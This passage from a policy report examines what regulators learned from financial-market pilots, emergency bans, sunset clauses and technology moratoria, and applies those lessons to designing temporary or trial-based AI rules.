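*The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* (Albuquerque, Song and Yao, 2019) estimates that the trial's wider price steps cut the share prices of small-spread companies by 1.75% to 3.2%. Higher trading costs explained only a small part of the fall. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Ends Tick Size Pilot Program, Study Assails Cost, Effectiveness* (2018) reports an estimate by Pragma Securities that the trial cost investors $300 million. That figure is less reliable than the others because Pragma is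 a trading firm with a stake in the outcome.

The trial ended on time. Normal steps returned on 1 October 2018, and the exchanges went on collecting data for six months, according to Markets Media's *SEC to End Tick Size Pilot Sep 28* (2018). The SEC did not make the wider steps permanent. The trial could not test the original hope that wider steps would lead more companies to go public, since it covered only companies that already had, and no founder would list a company because of a rule due to expire in two years. It did show that wider steps had a substantial cost, which Congress had nearly imposed without knowing.

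In 2024 the SEC went the other way and adopted half-cent steps for certain stocks, this time without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge by exchanges in October 2025. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) then put off compliance until November 2027, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules* reports. Two months before the order, Citadel Securities' *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) proposed a randomized trial of half-cent steps in 60 heavily traded stocks. Citadel Securities makes money from trading, so it has an interest in the result, but random selection and public data would limit how much that interest could bias it. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that the SEC may propose further changes to its market rules in early 2027, before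 anyone has to comply with the half-cent rule.

### One trial and hundreds of studies

The SEC encouraged outside researchers to study its short-selling trial, and the exchanges and a dealers' association published monthly data on short sales. Researchers later used the trial to study questions it was never meant to answer, such as whether the threat of short selling changed companies' inventions, dividends or workplace safety, or even how stock analysts rounded their forecasts. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) found more than 80 such papers. Together with the early studies, they had tested 434 different outcomes.

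A conventional test reports a "significant" effect in 5% of cases where there is none. If researchers run S independent tests and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^S.

If a rule has no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They usually measure strength by the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). The threshold for a single test is about 2. Heath and colleagues recommend 2.5 after five earlier findings from the same trial and 3 after twenty, and they calculate a threshold of 3.86 for the 434th outcome.

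The original papers reported significant effects for 219 of the 434 outcomes. Only about 10% remained significant after the correction. These included several measures of short-selling activity, which the trial directly changed.

Chance cannot explain all the rest. If the trial had affected nothing, 434 independent tests should have produced about 22 false findings, and it would take more than 4,000 tests to produce 219. Some of the effects may be real but too weak to pass the stricter standard. Researchers may also have left unsuccessful tests unpublished, or tried several methods and reported the one that worked. *The Road to False Positives*, a reanalysis of studies of the same trial, supports the last explanation. It found that researchers' choices of sample and method produced significant results where other reasonable choices would not have.

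The SEC relied partly on outside studies when it repealed the price test. But it had asked its own main questions, about trading and prices, before anyone searched the data for other effects, so the repeal rested on the more reliable part of this literature. Before a regulator begins a trial, it should publish the few outcomes it will base its decision on, and it should treat anything researchers find later as a reason for another trial.

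### Emergency bans on short selling

The SEC had time to plan its trials, but not the ban it imposed in September 2008. Days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, it prohibited almost all short selling in the shares of financial companies. The list began with about 800 companies and grew to nearly 1,000 as exchanges added firms such as General Electric and General Motors. The ban ended on 8 October, after three weeks. Britain's ban lasted until January 2009, and regulators in most other large markets also imposed some restriction.

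*Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective?* (2023) explains why the effects of short-selling bans are hard to measure. Regulators impose the bans in response to shocks that also move prices. If shares covered by a ban keep falling, the fall alone doesn't show whether the ban failed or the companies were in more trouble.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) matched each banned American stock with a similar one that traders could still sell short. Short selling in the large banned stocks fell by about 77%. Their spreads widened sharply compared with those of the matched stocks, and their prices became more volatile within the day. The prices of banned shares rose at first, but the government announced its plan to rescue the banks at the same time. Companies added to the list after that news saw no similar rise, which suggests that the rescue plan, rather than the ban,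 raised the prices.

*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) found the same pattern in more than 16,000 stocks across 30 countries. The bans started and ended on different dates, and some covered only "naked" short selling, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares, so it is less likely that one event explains the results. The bans reduced liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, especially for small companies' shares. They also made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly those of American financial companies, where the rescue plan is again the more likely cause.

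Regulators imposed the bans because they feared that a collapsing share price would frighten a bank's depositors and lenders into withdrawing their money. They can reasonably reply that stopping a run is worth a few weeks of wider spreads, and trading data cannot show whether the bans helped to do that. *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (Beber, Fabbri, Pagano and Simonelli, 2021) tested this more directly, using estimates of how likely each bank was to default. In 2008 and again in the eurozone crisis, the estimated risk rose more for banks under a ban than for similar banks without one. This does not prove that the bans did harm, because regulators may have chosen banks that were weaker in ways the comparison missed, but it removes most of the reason to think that the bans calmed depositors or lenders. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, told Reuters at the end of 2008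 that the commission "would not do it again".

In March 2020, as markets fell in the pandemic, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned new short positions for about two months, although twelve years of research had mostly counted against such bans. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did not ban them. Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, in *Banning Cassandra from the Market?* (2020), compared stocks in the two sets of countries and again found that shares covered by a ban were harder to trade and that their prices did no better.

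All these bans at least ended promptly, but a lighter measure from the same month eventually became permanent. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, temporarily lowered the threshold at which investors had to report a short position to officials from 0.2% of a company's shares to 0.1%. It renewed the order three times and let it lapse in March 2021, and the Commission wrote the lower threshold into permanent law the next year. Regulators found the extra information useful, and it cost investors little.

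### Temporary limits on risky products

Regulators have also used short-term powers to protect individual customers, which is closer to what AI rules try to do. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price is above a set level at a set time, and otherwise nothing. A contract for difference pays the customer the change in the price of an asset they don't own, usually with borrowed money that multiplies gains and losses. If the position is 30 times the customer's deposit, a price fall of just over 3% wipes out the deposit.

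Since January 2018, Article 40 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban or restrict a product across the EU if existing rules do not deal with a significant threat to investors and national regulators have not acted adequately. ESMA must review the measure at least every three months, and it lapses unless ESMA renews it. National regulators found that between 74% and 89% of customers' accounts lost money on contracts for difference, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer, depending on the country.

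ESMA banned the sale of binary options to ordinary customers from 2 July 2018. From 1 August it capped leverage on contracts for difference at ratios ranging from 30 to 1 down to 2 to 1, depending on the asset. Firms had to close a customer's positions when half the required deposit was gone, and could not pursue customers for more than they had paid in. Each firm had to publish the percentage of its customers who lost money.

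ESMA renewed each measure three times. The reviews had some substance; at the first renewal of the binary-options ban, for example, ESMA exempted a few lower-risk products, including some on which a customer could not lose the stake. After a year it let both measures lapse, because most national regulators had adopted permanent rules at least as strict. The short terms therefore worked as a sunset should, by giving national regulators a regularly reviewed deadline for permanent rules.

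It is harder to say how much the limits helped. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forecast in 2019 that its permanent limits would save customers between £267 million and £451 million a year. In Australia, where the regulator introduced very similar limits in March 2021, customers' net losses fell by 91%, from an average of A$372 million a quarter to A$33 million. But markets had been unusually volatile in the earlier period, so the limits probably explain only part of the drop.

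The best causal evidence comes from an American cap on borrowing in currency trading. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) compares American customers, whom the cap covered from 2010, with uncapped Europeans. Among the Americans, trading fell by 23% and the losses of those who had borrowed most fell by 40%. The cap was permanent, but it worked in the same way as ESMA's.

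Some customers escaped the European limits. ESMA warned in July 2019 that firms were encouraging customers to register as professionals, whom the limits did not cover, or to move their accounts to sister companies outside the EU. The studies that count losses within the regulated market leave out these customers.

The British ban on mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds was based on much less data. Mini-bonds are loans from the public to a company, which often lends the money on or buys property with it, and buyers usually cannot sell them. London Capital & Finance had sold about £237 million of them to some 11,600 people before it collapsed in January 2019. The FCA can make a rule without the usual public consultation if it needs to act quickly, but the rule can last no more than twelve months and the FCA cannot simply make it again. It used this power to ban firms from promoting the riskiest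 mini-bonds to ordinary savers from 1 January 2020.

The ban came almost a year after the collapse. The FCA consulted during the ban's initial twelve months, extended it to some similar listed bonds, and made it permanent from 1 January 2021. Its effect is almost impossible to measure because companies could usually issue mini-bonds without the FCA's permission, so officials had no regular record of who was selling them or how much buyers lost. Providers of contracts for difference, in contrast, knew the daily balance of every account.

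### Running an AI rule as a trial

In the earlier worked example, *e* was the share of the harm that a measure prevents, and it was one of the hardest values to estimate. The two SEC trials show that a regulator can measure it by first imposing the rule on only part of the market. The same approach would suit several AI rules, particularly those that cover many similar users and whose results appear quickly.

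A regulator could test a duty on employers to offer human review of automated rejections by staggering its start. It could list the employers that use software to reject job applicants, draw half of them at random to start now, and have the rest start a year later. Nobody would go unprotected for longer than under an ordinary transition period, since every employer must comply by the later date. The regulator would publish the deciding outcome in advance, which might be the share of qualified applicants from a disadvantaged group who get an interview.

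The trial has to be large enough. The usual formula for the number of applicants in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the interview rates without and with the rule. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% standard. Suppose the rule raises the rate from 10% to 12%. Each group then needs about 3,800 applicants. But applicants to the same employer face the same habits, so each tells the regulator less than an independent case would. With 100 applicants per employer, and 5% of the variation due to differences between employers, the figure rises almost sixfold, to about 22,800 applicants or some 230 employers in each group. A national authority could manage that, provided the government has created one.

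Experiments would be easier with chatbots in one respect, because companies already test new features on random samples of users. A regulator could require a company to test a safeguard, such as faster referral to a crisis line, in the same way and give the data to outside researchers. Even rare harms would be measurable. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm each year and the safeguard halved that rate, about 470,000 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The largest chatbots have many times that number of users. The regulator would have to check for harm in health records or follow-up surveys, because a company's logs don't record what happened to users.

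A voluntary scheme such as the UK's regulatory sandbox would not give the same evidence, because the firms that choose to enter may differ from those that don't. A natural experiment can be better, and economists have studied Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT by comparing Italian users with people in countries where the service stayed open.

Other measures do not suit a trial because the rule for one group changes what happens to the other. If only half of the image generators had to label their pictures, people might trust the other half's unlabelled pictures more than before. The SEC's trials had a milder version of this problem, since traders could move from one group of stocks to the other. It would also be wrong to leave a random half of the public exposed to "nudification" apps, whose harm is not in doubt.

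Rules for the most capable models are the hardest to test by experiment. Only a few companies make such models, so a randomized trial would compare two or three firms with two or three others, and a model that is unsafe in one country can do damage in every country. If the danger is a catastrophe that might happen once, no sample size helps. A trial that ended without a catastrophe would have the weakness that the New York Stock Exchange noticed in 2007, because a calm year is poor evidence about a crisis.

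Trials also need a legal basis. In 2018 the SEC adopted a trial on the fees that exchanges charge, with a control group and provisions for ending it automatically or stopping it early. Exchanges sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court struck it down before it began, ruling that Congress had not authorised the SEC to impose costly rules on some firms merely to find out whether there was a problem. European law may be more open to trials. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice let lawmakers start carbon trading with some industries and leave out competing ones, because the scheme was new and complex and lawmakers had to review it. An AI law could avoid the doubt by authorising the regulator to phase in a duty at random and setting a time limit for doing so.

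Where no trial is possible, the SEC's 2010 rule on short selling is a better model than the bans of 2008. It takes effect when a stock falls by 10%, ends at the close of the next day, and applies to every company in the same way, so officials do not have to choose in a panic which companies to protect. An AI regulator could similarly set a rule in advance that suspends a feature for 30 days after a certain number of confirmed serious incidents. Each time the rule applied, researchers could compare products just above the threshold with products just below it as a natural experiment.

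## Legislative records: sunset clauses

The SEC's two trials and ESMA's three-month limits on risky financial products all ended, and officials had data on each before deciding what to do next. Legislators also put end dates in laws on subjects from terrorism to AI, but they often renew those laws with much less information.

### Three kinds of clause

The simplest sunset clause is automatic expiry without a review. Other clauses require a review before the expiry date. In Texas, a commission must report on how well a state agency works, and the agency closes after about twelve years unless the legislature votes to keep it. A third kind requires a review but sets no end date. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. This kind is the weakest of the three because the law stays in force even if the review is late,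 poor or never done.

### Two theories

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that a temporary law lets legislators respond to a new risk with the little they know, then decide again after seeing the law at work. An end date also means that supporters must win a vote to keep the law, whereas opponents of a permanent law must win a vote to repeal it. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) recommends temporary laws for fast-changing technologies if legislators evaluate them before they expire.

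The rival theory is that an end date mainly makes a strong measure easier to pass. A legislator who would reject a permanent surveillance power may accept one for four years. When the power comes up for renewal, officials rely on it, and nobody wants the blame if it lapses and something goes wrong. Rebecca Kysar, writing in 2006 about temporary American tax provisions, added that each renewal gives lobbyists another reason to come back.

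Some invented numbers show when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose a law is not worth having. As a permanent law it has a 30% chance of passing, and legislators would repeal it with a probability of 5% a year, so it would last 20 years on average. The expected time in force is 0.3 × 20 = 6 years. With a three-year sunset clause, its chance of passing rises to 50%. If legislators renew it with probability r each time, the expected time in force is

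0.5 × 3 / (1 − r).

The clause helps if r is below 0.75 and makes things worse if r is above it. The result is 3.75 years when r is 0.6 and 15 years when r is 0.9. The case for sunset clauses therefore depends heavily on how readily legislators renew bad laws.

### Reviews of state agencies

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Legislators soon found the reviews slow and expensive, and many of the agencies they examined were minor licensing boards. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their programmes. The campaign group Common Cause had earlier found that legislators closed roughly a fifth of the agencies reviewed by 1982.

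Texas kept its system, and since 1977 its legislature has abolished more than 90 agencies after a sunset review. It moved the work of over half of them to other agencies and closed about 40 outright, which is fewer than one in ten reviews. The reviews can still be useful with so few closures, because most agencies do something the state needs and the legislature often changes how a surviving agency works.

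The end date can also become a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill to extend several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Nobody had argued that Texas should stop licensing doctors, but Patrick wanted a special session for other measures, such as limits on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called one, and the legislature extended the agencies.

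### Emergency laws

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After a year of hearings and two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. The other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and access to business records, kept end dates. So did a 2004 surveillance power over suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

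Congress extended these three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. In the May 2011 debate, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that the government was relying on a secret reading of the law. Secrecy rules stopped him from explaining that reading, and Congress renewed the powers for four years.

In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the business-records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The end dates had guaranteed regular votes on the powers, but most legislators learned of the bulk collection from his leak. A federal privacy board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. Congress let the powers lapse for a day in June 2015, then renewed them without bulk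 collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and the Senate could not agree on further changes.

Congress has renewed its terrorism insurance scheme in a more considered way. After the 2001 attacks many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the losses from a large attack for three years. It has since extended the scheme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the scheme now runs until the end of 2027, 25 years after it began. The 2005 and 2015 extensions shifted more of the risk to insurers, and the 2007 extension added cover for domestic terrorism. The share of its premiums that an insurer must lose before receiving federal money rose from 7% in 2003 to 20% at the start of 2007, and the smallest total loss that triggers payment rose from $5 million to $200 million by 2020. The 2019 extension left the terms unchanged.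 The government had never had to pay a claim, so Congress had little evidence on how well the scheme would work.

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020 after a few days of debate, with a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. They kept them by 330 votes to 24, then by 484 to 76, and the third time without a count. Ministers dropped some powers early, including one to detain people who might be infectious, under which prosecutors had found every charge they reviewed to be wrong. The main powers ended on time in March 2022, although Parliament made wider use of video links in courts permanent through another law. But ministers had made most lockdown rules under a public health act from 1984, so the sunset clause never applied to the harshest restrictions.

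### Scanning messages for child abuse

Since December 2020, EU privacy law has covered messaging and webmail services, and it generally stops them from analysing what users send. Several companies had been scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, often by comparing an image's digital fingerprint with a database of known material. Facebook stopped scanning in Europe when the rules changed. Reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects companies' reports.

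In July 2021 the EU adopted an interim regulation that let companies scan voluntarily under certain conditions, such as having a person confirm newly discovered material before the company reported it. The regulation was due to expire in August 2024. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, but governments could not agree on it, so in April 2024 the EU extended the interim regulation to 3 April 2026.

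The regulation also required a review. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*, published in November 2025, found that the companies had not used the standard reporting form and that many governments had sent their data late, incomplete or not at all. The companies' error rates were not comparable. Google divided the items its human reviewers rejected by all the items its software had flagged, which gave 0.54% for 2024. Meta counted only the items it restored after a user complained, which gave 0.12% but left out mistakes that nobody appealed. The social app Yubo reported 13% for tools that look for new material and for adults grooming children.

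The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the benefits justified the intrusion. It saw no sign that the benefits fell short, and noted that authorities had identified thousands of children. Three weeks later it proposed a two-year renewal that did not depend on this review. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists evaluation and public consultation as "Not applicable". The Commission did no impact assessment because it saw no materially different option.

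On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103 to extend the regulation only to August 2027, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. It also wanted to limit what companies could scan. The governments insisted on the Commission's version, and talks broke down. Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the regulation lapsed on 3 April.

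This time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would continue scanning. heise online's *Chat control* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that companies were no longer permitted to scan private messages proactively, while an industry insider called the legal position cloudy. *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* (Tar, 2026) reported that the four companies faced a growing risk of lawsuits.

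The lapse had no visible effect on the number of reports in Germany. The federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips about child abuse a month, according to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. Reports from smaller services may have fallen, but there was no overall drop like the one in 2020, most likely because Meta decided to keep scanning. Meta accounted for over 99% of the material that the five reporting companies found in the EU in 2024, so the number of reports depends largely on what it does.

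Children therefore probably lost less protection than campaigners had feared. The clearest harm was to users, whose messages companies kept scanning without the legal exemption. The interim regulation's safeguards, such as human confirmation, complaint procedures and yearly reports, had lapsed with it, though general data protection law still applied. The companies took on a legal risk, but no regulator stopped them. The FDA's experience with e-cigarettes also showed that a lapse restores the old rule only if somebody enforces it.

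The regulation had expired and could not be extended, so the governments adopted its text as a new regulation on 2 July. Parliament was now at second reading, where opponents need an absolute majority of all members to reject or amend a text. That majority was 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), so the 311 votes that had defeated the extension in March would no longer have been enough. The procedure had put the burden back on opponents, which a sunset clause is supposed to prevent.

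Parliament found a majority for one change, which excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, those that only the sender and the recipient can read. The governments accepted the change on 23 July but said that it did not bind them in the talks on the permanent law (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The new regulation took effect on 31 July 2026 and expires on 3 April 2028. Rath reported the following week that an almost forgotten lawsuit against scanning without suspicion might now succeed (*Streit um Chatkontrolle*, 2026).

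The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) gives the Commission eighteen months from the start date to report, so the next review is due by the end of January 2028, about two months before expiry. Last time, lawmakers failed to agree on an extension in the three and a half months between proposal and expiry. If the permanent law is still unfinished, they will probably have to start on another renewal before they have the report.

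### China's interim rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Companies that offer text, image or similar generators to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data, act against illegal output and handle complaints. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the regulator's filing procedure for generative AI.

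The measures have no end date or fixed review date. In Chinese rule-making, "interim" usually means that officials expect to revise a rule, which can take a long time. China's interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026.

The government has added to the 2023 measures without repealing them. A technical document in 2024 set out how companies should test training data and outputs, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. In December 2025 the regulator published draft interim measures for chatbots that imitate human companions. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left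 it out in 2025.

Users in China got binding rules three years before most of the EU's AI Act was due to apply, with no break in protection like the one in Europe's scanning rules. But the regulator never has to show that the measures work, or that their political controls, such as the duty to uphold "core socialist values", are needed for safety. Even if the measures lapsed, it would not have to show either, as it might in Europe, because the body that wrote them could reissue them.

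### Time limits on blocking state AI laws

Legislators can also put a time limit on a ban on regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and that Congress needed time to write one national standard. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected that Congress offered no standard in the meantime.

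Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a proposed compromise cut the ban to five years, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Its supporters failed to revive it in the annual defence bill that autumn. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, with no time limit, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The three-year override that Trahan and Obernolte proposed in June 2026 was the next attempt with an end date.

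A shorter ban on state AI laws is easier to defend because people go without state protection for less time. It also gives companies a reason to accept a federal law, since state laws would return if Congress did nothing. Ten years is too long for that pressure to have much effect. Congress may also extend a ban past its end date. In 1998 it banned state taxes on internet access for three years to help a young industry grow, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry was well established.

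### Do sunsets prevent entrenchment?

The four temporary laws with the fullest records had eighteen renewals or renewal votes between them. Whether legislators changed the substance of a law is only a rough sign of whether they reviewed it, because a careful review can find that nothing needs changing.

| Law | First end date | Renewals that changed it | Renewals that left it much the same | Outcome |
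|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act surveillance powers | December 2005 | 2006, 2015 | Seven, from 2005 to 2019 | Fourteen permanent in 2006; the rest lapsed in 2020 |
| US terrorism insurance | December 2005 | 2005, 2007, 2015 | 2019 | Runs to 2027 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | March 2022 | None | Three six-monthly votes | Main powers ended on time |
| EU message scanning | August 2024 | 2026 | 2024 | Runs to April 2028 |

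Legislators changed the law in six of the eighteen cases. Two of those changes, on surveillance in 2015 and scanning in 2026, came with a lapse and a public dispute over privacy. Only the Coronavirus Act ended on schedule, and the emergency had largely passed by then. These cases give little support to the claim that sunset clauses prevent entrenchment, though the clauses did give opponents an occasion to win limits they might not otherwise have won.

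The table also has a selection problem. Legislators attach end dates to laws they already distrust, and researchers study the famous ones, which often lasted. The table is therefore unlikely to include minor laws that expired quietly. A fair test would compare laws that have sunset clauses with similar laws that don't. Most controversial permanent laws also survive, so a high renewal rate does not prove that the clauses were useless.

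The Patriot Act allows a partial comparison because only some of its powers had end dates. The act made it easier for the FBI to demand records with "national security letters", which need no judge's approval, and it set no end date for that power. Congress restricted the letters anyway, in 2006 and 2015, in the same laws that renewed the expiring powers. The end dates may have helped to reform a power they did not cover. If so, comparing powers with and without end dates would understate the effect of the end dates.

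End dates can also fail simply because officials don't finish the required work in time. The EU is reviewing the older active substances in biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives, and products containing them can stay on sale under national rules until it decides. According to the Council of the EU, lawmakers extended the review programme in 2009, in 2013 and again recently, to the end of 2030, because most national authorities missed their deadlines. Letting the programme expire would have punished companies for the authorities' delay, so another extension was almost inevitable.

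An interim AI rule with an end date should therefore require an evaluation at least a year before that date, based on data that companies must supply in a set format. If the rule permits a risky practice under safeguards, as the scanning regulation did, the safeguards should last as long as any company continues the practice.

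## Case histories: moratoria on technologies

A moratorium, unlike a law with a sunset clause, may have no end date. The short-selling bans of 2008 and 2020 were brief, and trading data showed their effects. Halts on a whole technology can last for decades and usually leave no such data. Five questions make them easier to compare: who could enforce the halt, what stopped, what evidence people meant to gather, what would lift it, and how it ended.

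### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the work after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other researchers, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most other work in the field could continue.

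Nobody could enforce the letter, yet no researcher is known to have defied it. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the people asking for the halt were giving up their own experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American work, also supported them. Under the letter's terms, work could resume once researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new organisms from spreading. The letter also proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

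About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

Most of the evidence on the risks of recombinant DNA came after the halt. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria, and the mice rarely became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onward as such results came in. The danger turned out to be small, so the pause probably prevented little harm, but it was a reasonable precaution because it delayed only a narrow set of experiments by seven months.

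Critics object that the scientists were judging their own work. Most people at Asilomar were molecular biologists, and the organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities for several months while a panel of residents examined them. The residents let the work proceed with some extra safeguards, so in this case outsiders reached much the same answer as the scientists.

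### Two American pauses on virus research

Some virologists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, to learn which natural strains to watch for. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In 2011, two teams reported making bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year.

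In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask researchers with other funding to join the pause. The original definition of the restricted work was too broad. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, including some that aimed to produce mice that could catch MERS, which researchers needed for testing drugs and vaccines.

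During the pause, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits that ran to more than a thousand pages, and an advisory board spent about eighteen months on its recommendations. The board concluded that only a small part of this research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the health department lifted the pause and began requiring a special review before it would fund such experiments. That review covered only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that it was secret.

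In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that started a new pause on federally funded gain-of-function research. The order covers any infectious agent or toxin, while the 2014 pause covered only three groups of viruses. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. By that summer the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to produce a replacement policy, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without one.

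The 2014 pause had no deadline, but its plan for producing the evidence worked, although it took three years. The 2025 order had a strict deadline and much less of a plan. Officials lose nothing by missing such a deadline, because the pause continues and the burden falls on researchers.

### Insecticides and bees

In January 2013 the EU's food safety agency reported that three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant, put bees at risk through dust, nectar and pollen. Member states did not have enough votes to either approve or block a restriction, so the European Commission imposed one. From December 2013 farmers could no longer use the three substances on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape, or on most cereals sown in spring. They could still use them in greenhouses and on some other crops, including sugar beet.

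The restriction had no expiry date, but the Commission promised to start reviewing new evidence within two years. In February 2018 the agency concluded that most outdoor uses endangered honeybees or wild bees. The EU then banned all outdoor use from December 2018. Bayer challenged the 2013 restriction and lost in both EU courts, the second time in 2021.

A slow review did less damage here than in the pesticide cases the GAO examined, because bees stayed protected while officials read the studies. The manufacturers also had a reason to supply data, since only better evidence could restore their sales.

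Governments then weakened the ban with exemptions. EU law lets a member state authorise a banned pesticide for up to 120 days if it has no other reasonable way to contain a threat to crops. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted more than 200 such authorisations from 2019 to 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. Some governments authorised neonicotinoids for sugar beet year after year. The food safety agency examined 17 of these authorisations from 2020 and judged them all justified, mostly because farmers lacked good alternatives. In January 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not grant such exemptions for seeds treated with a substance that the EU had expressly banned for that purpose.

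Even without the exemptions, the benefit to bees would be hard to estimate. Many farmers switched to pyrethroids, older insecticides that can also harm bees. Weather, parasites and the loss of wild flowers also affect bee numbers, and because the restriction started across the EU on the same day, researchers had no similar region without it for comparison.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland and the EU

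In November 2005 nearly 56% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Researchers could still run field trials, and the government funded a 12-million-franc national research programme. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no environmental harm from the crops and that they would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit.

Parliament extended the ban a few months later. It has now done so five times, most recently to the end of 2030. Judged by the safety evidence, the ban has become entrenched. Supporters can answer that safety was only one of their reasons. Swiss farmers sell their produce as free of genetic modification, and many consumers want it that way. A government may reasonably keep a ban for such reasons, but it should then defend a permanent rule on those grounds. Calling the ban temporary lets Parliament avoid making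 that case each time it extends the ban.

After October 1998, the EU unofficially stopped approving new genetically modified crops. In June 1999, five governments announced they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. Applicants heard only that officials were still considering their files, so they had no decision to challenge in court.

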